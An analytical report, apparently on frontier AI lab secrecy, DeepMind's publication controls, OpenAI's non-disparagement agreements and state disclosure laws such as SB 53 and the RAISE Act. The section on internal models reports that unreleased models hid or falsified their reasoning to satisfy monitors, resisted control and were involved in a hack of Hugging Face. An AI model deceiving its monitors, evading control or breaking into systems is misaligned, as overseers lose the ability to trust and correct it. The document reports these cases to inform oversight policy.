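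The evidence supports a limited version of the funding argument. Competition explains most of the haste that outsiders have documented, while a shortage of money limits how long a lab can delay when its tests go badly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei announced the delay together with a call for legislation. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model in its own research would apply to rich and poor labs alike, and would remove the fear that a rival might skip it. But a lab with three months of cash would have to pay its researchers for most of that time without being able to use its best model in their work, which would give it another reason to look for a richer owner.

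## What secrecy does to safety work

Outsiders know how OpenAI shortened its safety tests mainly because people who had worked there spoke anonymously to reporters. A lab that controls what it publishes, who sees its contracts and what its staff may say can keep most of its safety record secret. How much this harms safety depends on what the lab withholds.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Labs keep secrets about their research methods, their models' abilities and test results, and their ownership and contracts. They also keep staff from saying some things in public.

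| What the lab keeps secret | Who benefits | How private ownership helps |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | The lab and its investors, and the public if the method is dangerous | Only a little: listed companies can also forbid publication, but university researchers need it for their careers |
| Abilities and test results | The lab, which avoids awkward questions before a release | A listed company must disclose problems that matter to its investors |
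| Ownership and contracts | Founders, investors and suppliers | A listed company must publish its accounts, large shareholders and important contracts |
| What staff may say | Managers, and investors who want good publicity | The company decides when staff can sell their shares |

Private companies differ most from listed ones in how secret their ownership is, though this also depends on the country. British companies must file a list of their shareholders, which is how the public knows who owned DeepMind in 2014. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, has named its main investors but has not disclosed how much each owns. Even in Britain, no rule required DeepMind and Google to publish the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the contract that was supposed to control any AGI.

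### Which secrets are worth keeping

Copying a research method costs much less than discovering it. If a careful lab publishes how it trained a better model, careless competitors can catch up without paying for the research, and the careful lab loses a lead it might have used to slow down. Some knowledge is also dangerous in itself, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon. These are good reasons to protect methods and model weights, and to withhold the exact questions that produced a dangerous answer, but they don't justify withholding the fact that the model gave one.

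Disclosing a model's failures is easier to justify than disclosing its abilities. A competitor that learns a model deceived its testers gains little except a reason to check its own. News of a model's abilities shows rivals what is possible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, knowing how close the others are can also make teams cut corners, though Emery and colleagues dispute how general that result is.

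When a lab keeps its failures secret, outside researchers cannot repeat its tests to check whether the tests measured the right thing. Only the lab's own employees can find a mistake, and the lab wants to release the model. Other labs may also repeat the failure, since they train their models in similar ways.

Secrecy about contracts and staff also prevents outsiders from checking whether a lab is keeping its promises. A lab has some good reasons to hide commercial terms, such as the price it pays for chips, but much less reason to hide who can overrule its safety team.

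Labs could avoid part of this conflict by showing their secrets to an independent inspector instead of the public. Safe Superintelligence let Nvidia examine its research before Nvidia invested, so even a very secretive lab can show its work to an outsider when it wants something in return.

### DeepMind's controls on publication

In 2013 DeepMind published the method behind its Atari program. By 2019 some of its researchers were complaining to Hodson that they had to fight through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a journal or conference. DeepMind believed it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. That concern has little to do with theft or misuse, and it is a poor safety reason for secrecy because people cannot prepare for a technology they have not heard about.

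Other researchers at Google met similar controls. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in December 2020 that a senior manager had told researchers writing a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The researchers then removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube, from their draft. Readers could still learn that recommendation systems cause problems, but not which system the researchers had in mind. Four staff researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, believed that Google was starting to interfere with important studies of possible harms.

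DeepMind tightened its publication rules further after merging with Google Brain. In April 2025 the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises the report, lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. DeepMind now aimed to stay ahead of its competitors.

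The argument about copying supports an embargo on new methods. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A weakness in ChatGPT affects its users whether or not Google describes it. DeepMind could have told OpenAI privately and published the paper once OpenAI had had time to fix the problem, as security researchers often do with software. A six-month wait is also long in this field, because the model a paper describes may be out of date by the time the paper appears.

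These reports are good evidence that DeepMind published less freely than before. They are weaker evidence of harm, since nobody has identified an accident that an earlier paper would have prevented. They are also little evidence that private ownership is to blame, because Google was a listed company throughout, and competition after ChatGPT's release explains the timing better.

Google, a publicly traded company, was also slow to publish test results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Between the Gemini release and that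 accusation, xAI, which was privately owned, released Grok 4 without a safety report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

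OpenAI pressured them to sign by threatening their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. A termination letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep the equity, according to a later Vox article quoted by Hasnain. Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, so refusing could have cost someone more than half of several years' earnings. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

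OpenAI could make this threat because it was private. An employee of a listed company can usually sell vested shares on the market before resigning. OpenAI's staff could generally sell only when the company arranged a sale, so many still had much of their pay tied up in OpenAI when they left.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so and had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published company documents with both men's signatures, including one that Altman had signed in April 2023. Both men therefore had the chance to know about the clause, though executives do sign documents they have not read closely. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov,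 a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of a brief by 12 former employees in Musk's lawsuit.

On 23 May, about a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The clause had been in place for five years before it became public.

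The argument about copying cannot justify these agreements, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects research methods. A ban on criticism protects the company's reputation, and it would have covered a former employee who believed that OpenAI was neglecting safety and gave away no technical secrets. In June a group of whistleblowers complained that the agreements were one of several hardball tactics OpenAI had used to stop workers from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, according to a New York Times article quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

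The threat worked without OpenAI having to carry it out, and nobody can count the warnings that former employees decided not to give the public.

### Models that only insiders can see

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer thought the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

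The public evidence that the stronger models exist is good. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The evidence that the models are hard to control is harder to check because it comes from anonymous staff, and the most worried employees are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, more than two dozen sources is a large number, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denies the problem in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money.

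Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing them, but the labs' own use can also be dangerous. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

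Keeping a model from customers also removes a check on it. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o absurdly flattering in 2025, users could see the problem. Only the lab's staff and whoever it invites can find faults in an internal model, and some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. The public also forms its opinion of AI from the models it can use. If the best ones stay inside the labs, voters and legislators will tend to underestimate what they are regulating.

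A lab can withhold a model from customers and still publish the test results, describe what went wrong and let outside researchers examine the model under supervision, without revealing how it trained the model. The danger of misuse is therefore a strong reason not to release such a model, but a weak reason to hide how it behaves.

### What the law makes labs disclose

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The state's governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

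The two laws are alike in most ways. The table draws on their texts, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labs with the fullest duties | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model they release | The same |
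| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Internal models | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same |
| Ownership | Nothing | A list of large owners |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks | No section on them |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

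New York opened its registration portal in November, and OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's attorney general has also set up a unit to enforce the law, the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

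A lab's revenue includes that of any company that controls it, so both laws can apply to Google DeepMind through Alphabet and to xAI through SpaceX. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so it is exempt from the fullest duties however powerful its models become. If it trains a model above the computing threshold, it must still report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risks. But it does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risks, and it must publish a basic report only when it releases something. California's legislators wanted to spare small companies behind the frontier, but their revenue test also exempts a company that has $8 billion of investors' money and may be at the frontier.

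**Internal models.** Both laws require a lab to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. The state receives summaries of the risks from internal models, but the public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the risk assessments of internal models public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

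The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is also narrow. Most of the reportable categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage. A lab must also report a model that deceives it to escape the lab's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A lab might not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

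**Investors.** The RAISE Act requires a large private lab to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 percent if the lab or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. By Morningstar's estimate, Musk owns 49 percent of the shares in SpaceX, xAI's parent, so xAI might not have to name him. This matters little, because securities law already makes SpaceX disclose his holding. A more serious problem is that a list of owners omits votes, vetoes and cloud contracts, which are often more important than shares. Safe Superintelligence, whose ownership outsiders know least about, has too little revenue to be required to file a list.

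California's SB 53 forbids labs from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It would not have protected the testers who told reporters about OpenAI's rushed evaluations. Employees outside these roles can still report violations under the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

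Fines are unlikely to deter the largest labs. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million every eight minutes. A public lawsuit by the attorney general might deter it more, particularly now that it is publicly traded.

The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Its AI Act requires developers to report directly to regulators, whereas California requires them to publish their disclosures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about the most serious risks.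 The code does not require them to publish their investors' terms. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

Regulators who receive a confidential report still need a way to check its accuracy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, and that disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better ones. But it also calls for California to get better at evaluating the companies. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), labs still write the reports themselves, and no California law requires an outside audit. A recent law creates government-approved auditors, but labs don't have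 to use them. Moses also says the labs' reports consistently underestimate threats, but gives no figures.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and release, including for models that never leave the lab. It also recommended wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and a US Justice Department task force is already targeting California's existing AI laws. A bill passed in 2027 would usually not take effect until January 2028, unless two thirds of the legislature voted to speed it up.
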